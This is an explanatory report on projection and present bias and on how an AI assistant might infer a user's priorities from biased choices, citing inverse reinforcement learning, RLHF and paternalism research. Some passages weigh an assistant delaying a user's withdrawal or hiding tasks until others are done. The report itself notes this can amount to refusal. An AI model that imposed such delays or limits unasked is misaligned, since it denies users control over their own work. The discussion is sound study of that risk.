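The hungry workers allowed for being full next week, but not enough. If they had predicted perfectly, 26% would have chosen the unhealthy snack, the same share as among workers who were full both times, but 42% did. That is about two thirds of the way from 78%, the share among workers who were hungry both times, to 26%. Workers who were full and choosing for a hungry afternoon moved a little over half of the way in the other direction. Treating these percentages as measures of value, which they are only loosely, gives a value of 0.3 to 0.4 for a. These workers were used to being hungry in the afternoon, so experience evidently doesn't remove the bias.

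Field studies find the same pattern with weather. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, estimate that customers are 3.95 percent more likely to return a cold-weather item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. If that is a proportional increase, an item with a 10% chance of being returned would have a 10.4% chance. The effect is small, but returns are a particularly good measure because the same customer reverses the choice after the cold day has passed. If the cold had only reminded customers that they needed a coat, they would have no reason to send it back.

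In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 40 million vehicle sales and found that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel drives depend heavily on the weather that day. NBER's summary of an earlier version of the study, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), reports that a snowstorm raises the share of four-wheel drives among vehicles sold by almost one percentage point. It also reports that houses with swimming pools sold for 0.22 percentage points more than expected if they went under contract in the three hottest months, and 0.18 less if they did so in the three coldest, a difference of about $1,600 on an average house. Buyers who agree to a purchase in August typically move in around October, when the next pool season is furthest away.

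None of the rational accounts that Busse and colleagues considered fully explains their results, but they don't attribute the results to projection bias alone. A sunny day may also draw attention to the open roof. The remedy may depend on which explanation is right, since a reminder of the other considerations might fix a problem of attention but do little for someone who can't imagine feeling differently.

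Weather is also a mild influence, and stronger states can shift people's valuations much further. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people receiving treatment for heroin addiction chose between cash and an extra dose of their medication five days later. Those asked just before their current dose valued the extra one almost twice as much as those asked just after. In another, the will to live of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care fluctuated by an average of 30% within 12 hours. The effect of Ruth's evening after a rejection presumably falls somewhere between that of cloudy weather and those of these states, but the studies don't show where.

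### When a feeling is information

Some of Ruth's feelings about the grant distort her judgement, but others are useful evidence. If she dreads working on it because her co-applicant has stopped answering messages, her dread reflects a real problem with the project's prospects, and she may feel it before she can put the problem into words. Psychologists call this integral emotion because the matter itself causes it. Dread caused by a bad night's sleep and a rude finance office is incidental emotion, which comes from elsewhere and gives her no information about the grant.

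A system can look for signs of whether a lower rating reflects Ruth's mood or a real change in her goals. If she marks down everything on Thursday, from the grant to her Spanish class, a bad day probably explains it. If she marks down only the grant, and does so again the following Tuesday, the cause is probably the grant. Neither sign is conclusive. A serious diagnosis could give her good reason to lose interest in everything, and the rejection letter mainly affects her feelings about grants but is also evidence about her chances with the next one. The most reliable way to find out is to ask her what changed.

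There is also a good case for not treating emotion as an error. Projection bias is a mistake about future preferences, so it gives no reason to doubt a choice whose consequences will be over before the mood changes. A hungry person is right to consider their hunger when ordering dinner. If Ruth is too upset to write well tonight, it makes sense to do something else, and her assistant should let her. Her mistake was to apply her new ranking to the whole month.

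People's calm preferences aren't necessarily more correct, either. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, researchers asked people whether they would accept gruelling chemotherapy for three more months of life. Among healthy people, 10% said yes, compared with 42% of cancer patients. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that a day of life becomes more valuable when death is near, and that healthy people underestimate this change. On that reading, the calm group was wrong, because considered preferences require information as well as calm, and the calm people lacked information that the frightened people had. An assistant could make the same mistake if it treated Ruth's old, composed statement as what she really wants and dismissed her recent, distressed one as noise.

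Loewenstein and colleagues advise some caution about treating every effect of projection bias as harmful. Exaggerated fear of becoming disabled, for example, might offset people's tendency to underestimate risks. They see no reason to expect the bias to do more good than harm overall. This seems right, but it doesn't help an assistant with an individual case. People also guard against the bias themselves, for example by counting to ten before replying or not shopping when hungry. If Ruth already discounts what she thinks on bad evenings, an assistant that discounts it again will overcorrect.

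### Recording circumstances, asking again and waiting

The assistant often can't tell what kind of feeling lies behind a statement, so it should keep the information that would help it decide later. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, recommends storing each fact with details such as its time, source and scope.

For Ruth's statement, that might be "Thursday, 18:40, typed in reply to a reminder, 20 minutes after a rejection from another funder, about the rest of the month". The assistant doesn't have to label her as upset, a kind of inference the law restricts in some settings. The rejection and the time of her statement are enough to show that it needs checking.

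Existing memory designs tend to handle feelings more bluntly. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, uses a filter that rejects any supposed preference that is merely a passing emotion or physical state. That is reasonable for a clean test set, but in an assistant it could discard Ruth's "I can't face this application" every week for two months, when the repetition is strong evidence that she doesn't want to do it. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a memory system that files a frustrated message about a deadline under obligations and makes that category easier to recall for a short time. The system keeps the message, but a ranking based on the same signal would move whatever had upset Ruth most recently up her list. *MemEmo* (2026) sets out a test closer to what a ranking system needs. It checks whether a memory system can update a user's emotional state without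 corrupting their stored preferences.

Recording the circumstances of a statement reduces the person's privacy. One sample question in *MemEmo* is why the user was upset ten months ago, and a system that can answer it holds a record of the user's past distress and its causes. An assistant could limit the loss of privacy by deleting its record of the circumstances once Ruth has confirmed or withdrawn the statement.

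The simplest check is to ask again at a different kind of moment. If the assistant asks about snacks at four o'clock every day, when the person is always hungry, the answers will be consistent but will still reflect the hunger. It could ask Ruth once on a working evening and once on a Sunday morning, avoiding the hour after bad news. If the two answers agree, mood is unlikely to explain them. If they differ, the assistant should show her both and let her choose, since it has no good reason to assume that the Sunday answer is right.

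Each repeated question interrupts Ruth and may suggest that her first answer was wrong. The assistant can avoid most of these interruptions by asking again only when the answer could change the order. Ruth values the grant application ten times as much as the expense report, so the grant would stay well ahead even if a bad mood halved its value. The grant and the book chapter, at 80 and 65, are close enough to justify asking again.

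Waiting periods suit changes that are hard to reverse. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that many US states require a delay between filing for marriage or divorce and the change in status. Busse and her co-authors suggest that laws could encourage sellers to help buyers into a "cool" state before a major purchase, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day*. The argument for delay is that, in the projection bias model, someone who can buy on any of many days but can't easily undo the purchase will on average buy too much, because one unusually good mood is enough to prompt a purchase.

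Abandoning a goal works the same way. Suppose that on one day in twenty Ruth feels bad enough to withdraw her application, and that her moods on different days are independent. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one such day is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If she had to confirm the withdrawal the next day, she would need two bad days in a row, and the chance would fall to about 7%. In practice, bad days tend to come in runs, so an overnight delay would help less than this, and a week's delay might be better.

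But if Ruth has good reason to withdraw, the delay corrects nothing, wastes her time and may feel insulting. Close to a deadline, it can amount to refusing her request. The assistant can reduce the harm by taking the grant off her list and stopping the reminders as soon as she asks, and offering to hold only the email to the funder until morning. Ruth should be able to send the email at once, and she should be the one to decide, on an ordinary day, which kinds of change ought to wait.

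## Inferring what matters from biased choices

Once an assistant has a list of Ruth's goals, it has to work out how much each one matters to her. Its evidence is what she says and a record of which task she started first each morning, a choice that deadlines and moods also affect. The standard method is to write a formula that predicts choices from values, then find the values that make the recorded choices most likely. The result depends heavily on the formula, especially on whether it accounts for bias.

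### The noisy choice model

The usual formula assumes that people choose better options more often, but not every time. If options A and B are worth v_A and v_B to someone, the probability that they pick A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_A − v_B)))

The parameter β measures how consistently a person chooses the better of two options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very large β they almost always choose the better option. At β = 1, they choose it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more than the other option, and 88% of the time when it is worth 2 more.

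Values in this model have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to the values of both options doesn't change the model's predictions, and neither does doubling every value while halving β. Designers therefore often fix β at 1 and measure values on the resulting scale, as the examples below do.

Economists call this the logit model and have used it since the 1970s. Machine learning researchers independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a model of travellers' route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. The model's recommendations improved the researchers'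 measure of route quality by 16–24%.

In the economists' models of noisy choice, people may choose sensibly and only appear erratic because the observer can't see everything they know. Some of the apparent noise in Ruth's record will likewise come from reasons that aren't in her mailbox.

The model assumes that noise averages out, whatever its source, but a bias doesn't. Suppose Ruth starts the expense report instead of the grant application on 80% of the mornings when the report is due. The model concludes that the report is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 units more to her than the application, so it copies her bias toward the task that is due into its estimate of what she values.

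### Adding an urgency bonus

The simplest repair is a bonus, u, that counts only when the report has a near deadline:

P(report over grant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_report + u − v_grant)))

On mornings without a deadline, u drops out. Suppose that on those mornings Ruth picks the report only 20% of the time. With β = 1, her two habits give two equations:

- With a deadline: v_report + u − v_grant = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39
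- Without one: v_report − v_grant = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39

The grant application is therefore worth 1.39 more to her than the report, and u is 2.77. The bonus is twice the difference in value, so it turns a clear preference for the application into an equally clear habit of doing the report. (The 1.39 has nothing to do with the factor of 1.39 for time estimates. It is just the logarithm of 4.)

If the record contains only mornings with a deadline, the system has one equation and two unknowns. Any value gap and bonus that add up to 1.39 fit equally well:

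| Report's value minus the application's | Bonus u | Picks report, with deadline | Picks report, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 50% |
| −1.39 | 2.77 | 80% | 20% |
| −4.00 | 5.39 | 80% | 2% |

Observing a few mornings without a deadline would help a great deal in choosing between the rows, while another hundred with a deadline would only make the estimate of 80% more precise.

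Even then, the estimates are rough. If Ruth has 20 mornings of each type and picks the report on 16 of one type and 4 of the other, the 95% range for u is about 1.2 to 4.3, and the application's lead over the report could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5. Forty mornings are just about enough to rank the two tasks correctly. People rarely face the same pair of tasks forty times, so a real system would have to pool different tasks and assume that all deadlines influence choices about equally.

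A new user has no record, so the system needs a starting guess based on other people. The chocolate experiment by Zhu and colleagues allows a crude one. Fitting the model to its two percentages (13.3% and 31%) gives a value of 1.87 for the two extra chocolates and 1.07 for the deadline, so the deadline influenced choices about as much as one extra chocolate. That estimate is an average over people with very little at stake, and it may not apply to grants.

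The calculation also assumes that β stays the same. If Ruth is tired in the evenings and her β falls to 0.5, she will pick the application over a report with no deadline 67% of the time instead of 80%. A system that still takes β to be 1 would infer that the difference in value between the two tasks is half its true size.

### What behaviour alone can't settle

Data from both kinds of morning show how much a deadline changes Ruth's choices, but not whether it should. Tomas, who faces real consequences for being late, could have the same 80% and 20% rates. For him the 2.77 is part of the report's value, so calling it a "bonus" assumes that it is a bias.

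Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions.

For any behaviour and any set of wants, however unlikely, the proof defines a planner that produces that behaviour no matter what the person wants. The planner and the wants together explain the behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour can't rule out those wants. More observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Caution doesn't protect an assistant that has to act on its guess, either. Whatever it does, for some set of wants that fits the behaviour it will fall short by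 at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the explanation, and some of the simplest explanations turn out to be absurd. For Ruth they would be:

| What Ruth wants | How she chooses | What a helpful ranking would do |
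|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She does these things regardless | Any order would serve equally well |
| Exactly what she does, whenever she does it | Flawlessly | Copy her choices |
| The opposite of what she does | She always picks the worst option | Reverse her choices |

These explanations are short because each needs only a description of Ruth's behaviour and a line or two more. A sensible explanation must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies, which takes more information. Worse, flipping both parts of a sensible explanation, so that Ruth wants to lose the grant and is bad at losing it, produces one that is about as simple.

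The middle row is the one that matters commercially, because a company that treats what people click as what they want has adopted it.

The theorem is about an observer with no assumptions, and nobody building an assistant is in that position. People constantly judge what others want and where they are going wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs that no amount of observation could supply, about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them plus enough data will be sufficient to infer what someone wants. They also point to studies in which these judgements differ between cultures, between individuals, and within one person depending on the order of the questions.

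Asking Ruth doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour that the system has to interpret. Her statement on Sunday that the grant comes first helps only if the system assumes that what she says when calm reflects what she values. That assumption seems reasonable. Whether she has a single true preference to find is a separate question, which the next section covers.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a partial solution, which is to look at how someone decides. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The call is the same in both cases, but anyone who could read her reasoning step by step could tell which she wanted. An assistant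 has weaker evidence of this kind. If Ruth opens both tasks and checks the amounts before starting the report, she has probably weighed them, but if she goes straight from a reminder to the form, she may not have.

### Assumptions and data that help

Each of the following additions narrows the possibilities, and each can fail:

| What the designer adds | What it does for Ruth's ranking | When it fails |
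|---|---|---|
| A deadline with no consequence adds no value | Separates the bonus from the value, given mornings with and without deadlines | Lateness has a cost the system can't see |
| She has the same bias in similar tasks | Lets the system pool many different choices | She rushes for deadlines at work and ignores them at home |
| Her choices are usually close to right | Rules out explanations in which she wants the opposite | The bias is strong, and the estimate drifts back towards copying it |
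| The system knows the value of some tasks | Shows the bias directly | The known value leaves something out |
| Her calm statements reflect her values | Gives evidence that deadlines don't affect | She states ambitions she wouldn't endorse on reflection |

Known values are probably the most underused evidence. Suppose Ruth has two claims that take equally long to file, one that pays $300 at any time this month and one that pays $200 but lapses at noon. She has time for only one today, and she may forget the $300 claim later in the month. If she keeps choosing the $200 claim when she could safely have filed the $300 one first, the system learns roughly what a deadline is worth to her in dollars, and can allow for it in choices that have no dollar figure. As with the coupons, the system must establish that her choice lost her something, because filing the urgent claim today and the other tomorrow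 is not a mistake.

### Assuming a bias, learning it and getting it wrong

The urgency bonus assumes one particular bias, and if the designer picks the wrong one, the system can misjudge what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives an example close to Ruth's. A graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month ahead, and still misses the deadline because of the planning fallacy. A system that models only present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

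The researchers therefore tried to learn the bias from data instead of assuming it. They simulated people moving around small grid maps where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward, and half chose noisily. A neural network learned how they planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. Because of the impossibility result, they had to assume that a person plans in the same way on similar maps, and also either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the system knows the rewards on most of the maps.

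The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by relying on the inferred rewards:

| How the system modelled the person | Average over 12 kinds of person | Perfect planner | Noisy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes noisy but unbiased planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network that learned the planning from maps with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
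| Exact planning formula, without a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues are lukewarm about it. Their network planned imprecisely, so on perfect planners it scored about 11 points lower than the exact formula. Learning looks better in the last column than they suggest. The exact formula did very well on people who fit its assumptions but very badly on people who chose noisily, as real people do.

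The larger obstacle for an assistant is a lack of data. The network trained on 7,000 complete plans, each covering every square of a map, while Ruth makes only a few choices a day, in tasks that are rarely alike. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between flexible learning and known biases. The urgency bonus is an example, because the designer assumes its form from psychology and the system estimates its size from Ruth's choices.

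Nobody will get the form exactly right either, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model grow into large errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a model of the person can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still produce values that are wrong by more than half the largest possible error. But their worst case distorts the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happened to be in the data, which is unlikely.

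The optimistic result requires a condition called log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the value of an option someone prefers never makes them switch away from it. Under that condition, the average squared error in the values is at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour, so a better model lowers this limit.

They also work out the case of short-sightedness, which they represent as a low δ (the ordinary discount factor), not as the b of present bias. The limit on the error grows with

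|δ₁ − δ₂| / ((1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂))

where δ₁ is the person's real discount factor and δ₂ is the one the system assumes. For 0.8 and 0.9 this is 5. For 0.98 and 0.99 it is 50, although the two factors are ten times closer together. The guarantee is therefore weakest for patient people with distant goals, which is a pity, because distant goals are the ones an assistant is most likely to neglect.

Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic result on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers moved their model from a near-perfect pilot towards one that imitated the players, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the researchers pooled the ten players into one average pilot and knew where the pad was. Hong and colleagues also assume throughout that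 the data fit only one set of values, whereas Ruth's deadline mornings alone fit more than one.

In her example too, any error in the assumed bonus changes the estimated difference in value by the same amount. Suppose the system has only the 80% figure and borrows a value for the bonus, u, from other people. If it assumes u = 1, it puts the report ahead by 0.39. If it assumes u = 2, it puts the application ahead by 0.61. The order is right for any assumed bonus above 1.39, which is half the true figure. A ranking can therefore be right even with quite a bad model when the goals are far apart in value. For Tomas, any borrowed bonus above 1.39 gives the wrong order.

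Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of bias and compared ways of inferring their goals from their choices. A system that treated a biased person's choices as merely noisy sometimes ended up further from the truth than one that ignored the choices and kept its initial guess. A system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed only noise.

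### When a biased person is easier to read

Chan and colleagues found that biased people can reveal more about their values than rational ones, as long as the system has the right model of the bias. In their traffic example, a driver who plans well ahead merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, because that works out best either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed and stays put if they don't, so an observer can tell how they feel about speed.

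Present bias can do the same for Ruth's tasks. Take the earlier case of a b of 0.6 and tasks that each take effort valued at 10. An unbiased person's record would sort the tasks into two groups, those done and those never planned. Ruth's record sorts them into three, because she also plans some that she then drops:

| What Ruth did | Benefit of the task |
|---|---|
| Never planned it | Below 10 |
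| Planned it and dropped it | Between 10 and 16.7 |
| Planned it and did it | Above 16.7 |

This works only if the system uses the correct value of b. If it used 0.8, it would place the upper boundary at 12.5 and underrate many of the tasks she dropped. If it didn't account for present bias, it would interpret every dropped task as a change of mind.

Noise is informative for a similar reason. Someone who always picks the better of two tasks shows which one is better but not by how much, while someone who picks it 80% of the time shows both. In the simulations, every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had some strength at which it made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did, given enough observations. Many other strengths, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse. The possible gain is still a reason to keep modelling the bias, even when it would be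 easier to discard the odd choices.

People who are still finding out what they like pose a related problem. Ruth may have taken on her first doctoral student this year and not know whether she enjoys supervising. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show that what an observer can learn from such a person depends on how the person learns. If all the observer knows is that the person's choices will, on average, become as good as the best single option, it can find that option simply by predicting that the person will repeat their last choice. But no method can reliably recover how much the person values the other options, because someone who settles on a favourite stops producing evidence about the rest. If the person keeps choosing noisily while their estimates of what they like improve, the observer can recover all the values.

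Once Ruth has settled into a routine, her record may show that research comes first but give little evidence of how she orders teaching, supervising and reviewing. To rank all four, the assistant would have to ask her.

### Attention and foresight

Modeling Ruth's choice with an urgency bonus assumes that she considered both tasks and gave the report extra credit. Zhu and colleagues suggested instead that a deadline draws attention away from the payoff, so she may hardly have considered what the grant is worth. Both accounts can fit the same record, but they lead to different remedies. A reminder of the payoff may be enough if she isn't thinking about it, but it won't be if she feels an urge she can't resist.

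*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models attention directly. A simulated driver chooses which objects to keep in mind by weighing each one's usefulness against the mental effort. Its choices also reflect habitual tendencies to notice or overlook certain things. It then plans as if only the chosen objects existed. The system estimates the driver's habitual tendencies from its driving.

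In one test, a driver who overlooked ice drove across it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that drivers see everything, so it could only explain this by supposing that the driver liked ice or chose erratically. No set of values could reproduce the original driving, because it resulted from a failure to notice the ice. Even the best explanation the method found produced driving that was more erratic and mainly used one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often.

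The researchers then tried to infer the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers. They succeeded for ice and traffic cones, but had much more trouble with parked cars, where hitting one ended the trip. When the stakes are that high, drivers pay attention whatever their habits, so their habits have little effect on what they do. By the same logic, the system would learn about Ruth's tendency to overlook things mostly from her small decisions.

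To rank a person's goals, an assistant needs to infer both their values and their biases, but this method takes the driver's values as known and infers only the bias. All the drivers whose habits it estimated were simulated, although some of the traffic scenes came from real roads.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied real people doing two computer tasks. In one, 52 participants crossed a busy road, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a highway. The model assumes that people's values stay fixed while the number of steps they plan ahead changes from moment to moment. For someone like Ruth, that would mean caring about the grant just as much on Tuesday as on Sunday, but planning only an hour ahead when her inbox is full.

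The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched what participants did in rounds that the researchers had kept out of the training data:

| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each round | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies from moment to moment | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no values inferred | 68.9% | 79.4% |

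Letting foresight vary helped, but plain imitation predicted better than any method that inferred values. A team that judged its assistant only by how well it predicts the user's next action would therefore choose imitation, which copies the user's biases.

The road-crossing task shows why it is still useful to infer values. The inferred values favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten types of situation compared, yet participants waited more often in six of them. In the model, the waiting comes from how people plan rather than from a preference for standing still. That is plausible here because the game awarded points for progress, but there is no such score for checking what is inferred from Ruth's mornings.

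Kim and colleagues also found that the inferred foresight correlated modestly with participants' questionnaire scores for anxiety and impulsivity. One correlation weakened once the researchers accounted for task performance, and the other was positive in one task and negative in the other. They warn against using the measure for diagnosis. Still, a system that models someone's biases to rank their goals may end up storing guesses about their temperament.

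### Giving less weight to suspect choices

A designer could also leave out any model of a particular bias and simply trust some choices less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method by which developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. RLHF typically uses the noisy choice model with the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own:

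β_new = logistic(k(θ − D_f))

Here logistic(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and D_f is the probability, as estimated by a language model acting as a judge, that a bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ sets how much suspicion the system tolerates, and k sets how sharply its trust falls beyond that point. In the main experiment θ was 0.40 and k was 30, which makes the formula almost a switch:

| Judge's estimate D_f | β_new |
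|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.998 |
| 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.002 |

When β is close to zero, the model predicts a nearly equal chance of either choice whatever the values are, so the observed choice has almost no effect on the estimated values. A D_f of 0.6 therefore has nearly the same effect as deleting the comparison.

For the main test, the researchers used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, each with an unbiased answer and one typical of the bias. They simulated human feedback in which three out of four labels favoured the biased answer, trained a chatbot on it, and measured how often the chatbot gave the unbiased answer. The rate was 42.4% before this training, 67.6% after training with the adjusted β, and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β.

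When three quarters of the labels favour the biased answer, the noisy choice model values that answer ln(3)/β higher than the other. This difference is positive for every β, so no fixed β could have corrected the result. A lower β models people's choices as more random, but it doesn't change which answer they favour. The adjusted β works because it keeps the one good label and gives almost no weight to the three bad ones.

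The gain depended on how well the judge recognised the bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, which is about chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a judge performing at chance did no harm, but accuracy with the fixed β averaged 1.7%, so it could hardly have fallen.

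On a smaller set of 205 questions, a judge that scored only the situation gave 9.4% accuracy, no better than the 9.9% without any adjustment, while a judge that scored the answer the person chose gave 54.6%. This result is relevant to deadlines because distrusting everything Ruth does near one would discard the mornings when she resisted it, which are some of the best evidence of what she values.

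It is doubtful that the method would work for ranking goals. The feedback was simulated, and every question had a right answer. A judge that could spot the biased answer therefore knew the right one, and the training passed this knowledge on. If Ruth starts with the expense report, a judge can tell whether that choice was biased only if it knows what the grant is worth to her, which is what the system is trying to find out. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge, reversing its scores where they were consistently backwards, but nobody has labelled examples of Ruth's biased and sensible choices.

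The near-switch also makes a personal ranking fragile. Suppose that on 100 mornings with a deadline, Ruth picked the report 80 times and the application 20 times, and that the judge trusts all 20 choices of the application. If it gives each report choice a D_f of 0.35, the fitted values put the report ahead by 1.38, almost the same as with no adjustment. If it gives each one 0.50, the application leads by 2.20. A slightly higher D_f from the language model is enough to change her top priority. Tomas's ranking would change in the same way because his record is identical, and there would be no sign of an error.

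Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in reinterpreting what people say they prefer. They defend the practice by saying they do it only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a fair answer for questions about probability. But experiments on urgency show the average effect on a group, not whether a deadline caused a particular person's choice.

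A more modest use of the idea seems safer. The assistant can compute Ruth's ranking twice, once with the suspect choices at full weight and once with them discounted. If the order stays the same, her bias doesn't matter for this decision and nobody needs to judge it. If the order changes, the ranking depends on those choices, and the assistant can ask her about them.

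## Deciding whose judgement a correction should follow

When Ruth's top priority depends on how much weight her deadline mornings get, the assistant has two rankings of the same goals. To call one a correction of the other, a designer needs a separate standard to judge them against. At least five standards are possible, and they conflict even over a single morning.

### Five standards and one morning

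On the morning when the application needs seven and a half hours, Ruth can have either her $200 reimbursement or a one in ten chance of $20,000.

| Standard | What it puts first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice at nine o'clock | The report | It can never reveal a mistake |
| Her plan from Sunday | The application | It ignores anything she has learned since |
| What she endorses afterwards | Depends on when someone asks | Luck affects the answer |
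| What she would choose if informed and calm | Probably the application | Nobody can observe it |
| An outside measure, such as money | The application | It leaves out whatever it doesn't count |

By the first standard, whatever Ruth does is right. Some critics of paternalism hold a view close to this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, summarises their argument that what outsiders call a mistake may not be one, since some people simply like brownies. Under this standard, an assistant can still help by supplying facts without judging Ruth's order. If it tells her that the application will probably take seven and a half hours, and she switches to it, the application becomes her present choice.

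The advantage of the earlier plan is that present bias doesn't distort it, because on Sunday both the effort and the reward lay in the future and the factor b shrank them equally. But Ruth also made that plan believing the application needed six hours, and perhaps before a bill arrived that she needs the $200 to pay. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a deeper dispute. Some people trust the earlier choice because temptation is weaker from a distance. Others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from afar. The paper points out that no record of choices can settle this.

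Siding with the plan also means siding with Ruth's future self. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) imagines a man called John who sees next year's John as a different person, less deserving of his concern. If John is right, neglecting his future is no error. Sunstein rejects this view and assumes that people should add up their well-being over their whole lives, with a reasonable discount for the future. Most people would probably agree, but this is still an assumption, and a system that corrects for present bias makes it too.

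Relying on what Ruth endorses afterwards can make good advice look bad. Suppose the assistant persuades her to do the application first. Nine times out of ten the funder turns her down, and she is $200 poorer. If she judges the advice by its result, she will usually regret taking it, even though it was worth $1,800 to her on average. The assistant should therefore ask her, before the result arrives, whether the decision made sense given what she knew at nine.

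The fourth standard corresponds to what this report calls considered preferences. It gives sensible advice only if "informed" is limited to information available at the time, such as how long the work will take. If "informed" included knowing whether the funder would say yes, then in nine cases out of ten an informed Ruth would file the report and skip the application.

An outside measure doesn't depend on Ruth's mood or memory, and it works well when she clearly wants what it measures. Money is a fair guide for choosing which of two expense claims to file. It is a worse guide for planning her whole morning, because it doesn't count a promise to the finance office or the bill she has to pay this week. Measuring well-being directly has a similar weakness, because people's ratings of their lives give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about. A survey that mentions the grant will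 make the grant seem to matter more.

A developer who never considers these standards will still use one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes an analysis by Carroll and colleagues of which moment in a person's life each training method favours. Methods that imitate people or infer goals from their behaviour favour the preferences people showed early on, in the demonstrations. Training on human feedback favours judgements people make after an interaction. Recommender systems favour whatever engages people right now.

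### Choice engines and the "as judged by themselves" test

Sunstein makes the most developed case for letting AI correct people's choices, using a tool he calls a choice engine. People tell it something about themselves and what they want, and it returns a recommendation or a short list. For example, someone might ask for a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and has eight hours of battery life.

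He starts with the failures of measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. Home energy reports save households money on average, but some households would pay not to receive them. In a large sample, the average person would pay about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A measure can therefore shift average behaviour in the right direction and still leave people worse off, if it mostly changes the behaviour of those who had no problem. An assistant that put a warning about false urgency above everyone's to-do list could fail in the same way. Tomas, whose account would be frozen if his report were late, might heed the warning, while Ruth ignored it.

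Advice fitted to the individual could avoid this, and Sunstein argues that AI need not share people's biases. In his main example, a car costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. One study he cites found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. Other research he cites found that buyers respond strongly to gas prices, which suggests they do pay attention to fuel. Sunstein accordingly says that anyone who wants to act on present bias has to demonstrate it first. He also warns that choice engines may know too little about the people they advise, or have biases of their own. (Sellers may also use them to exploit buyers, which a later section covers.)

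He distinguishes degrees of paternalism, using the example of retirement plans. A system that only offers a suitable menu need not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one puts small obstacles in the way of poor options, such as extra clicks or an "are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic one forbids them or makes them very hard to choose. In Ruth's case, a moderately paternalistic system would ask her to confirm before she opened the report, while a highly paternalistic one would hide the report until the application was finished.

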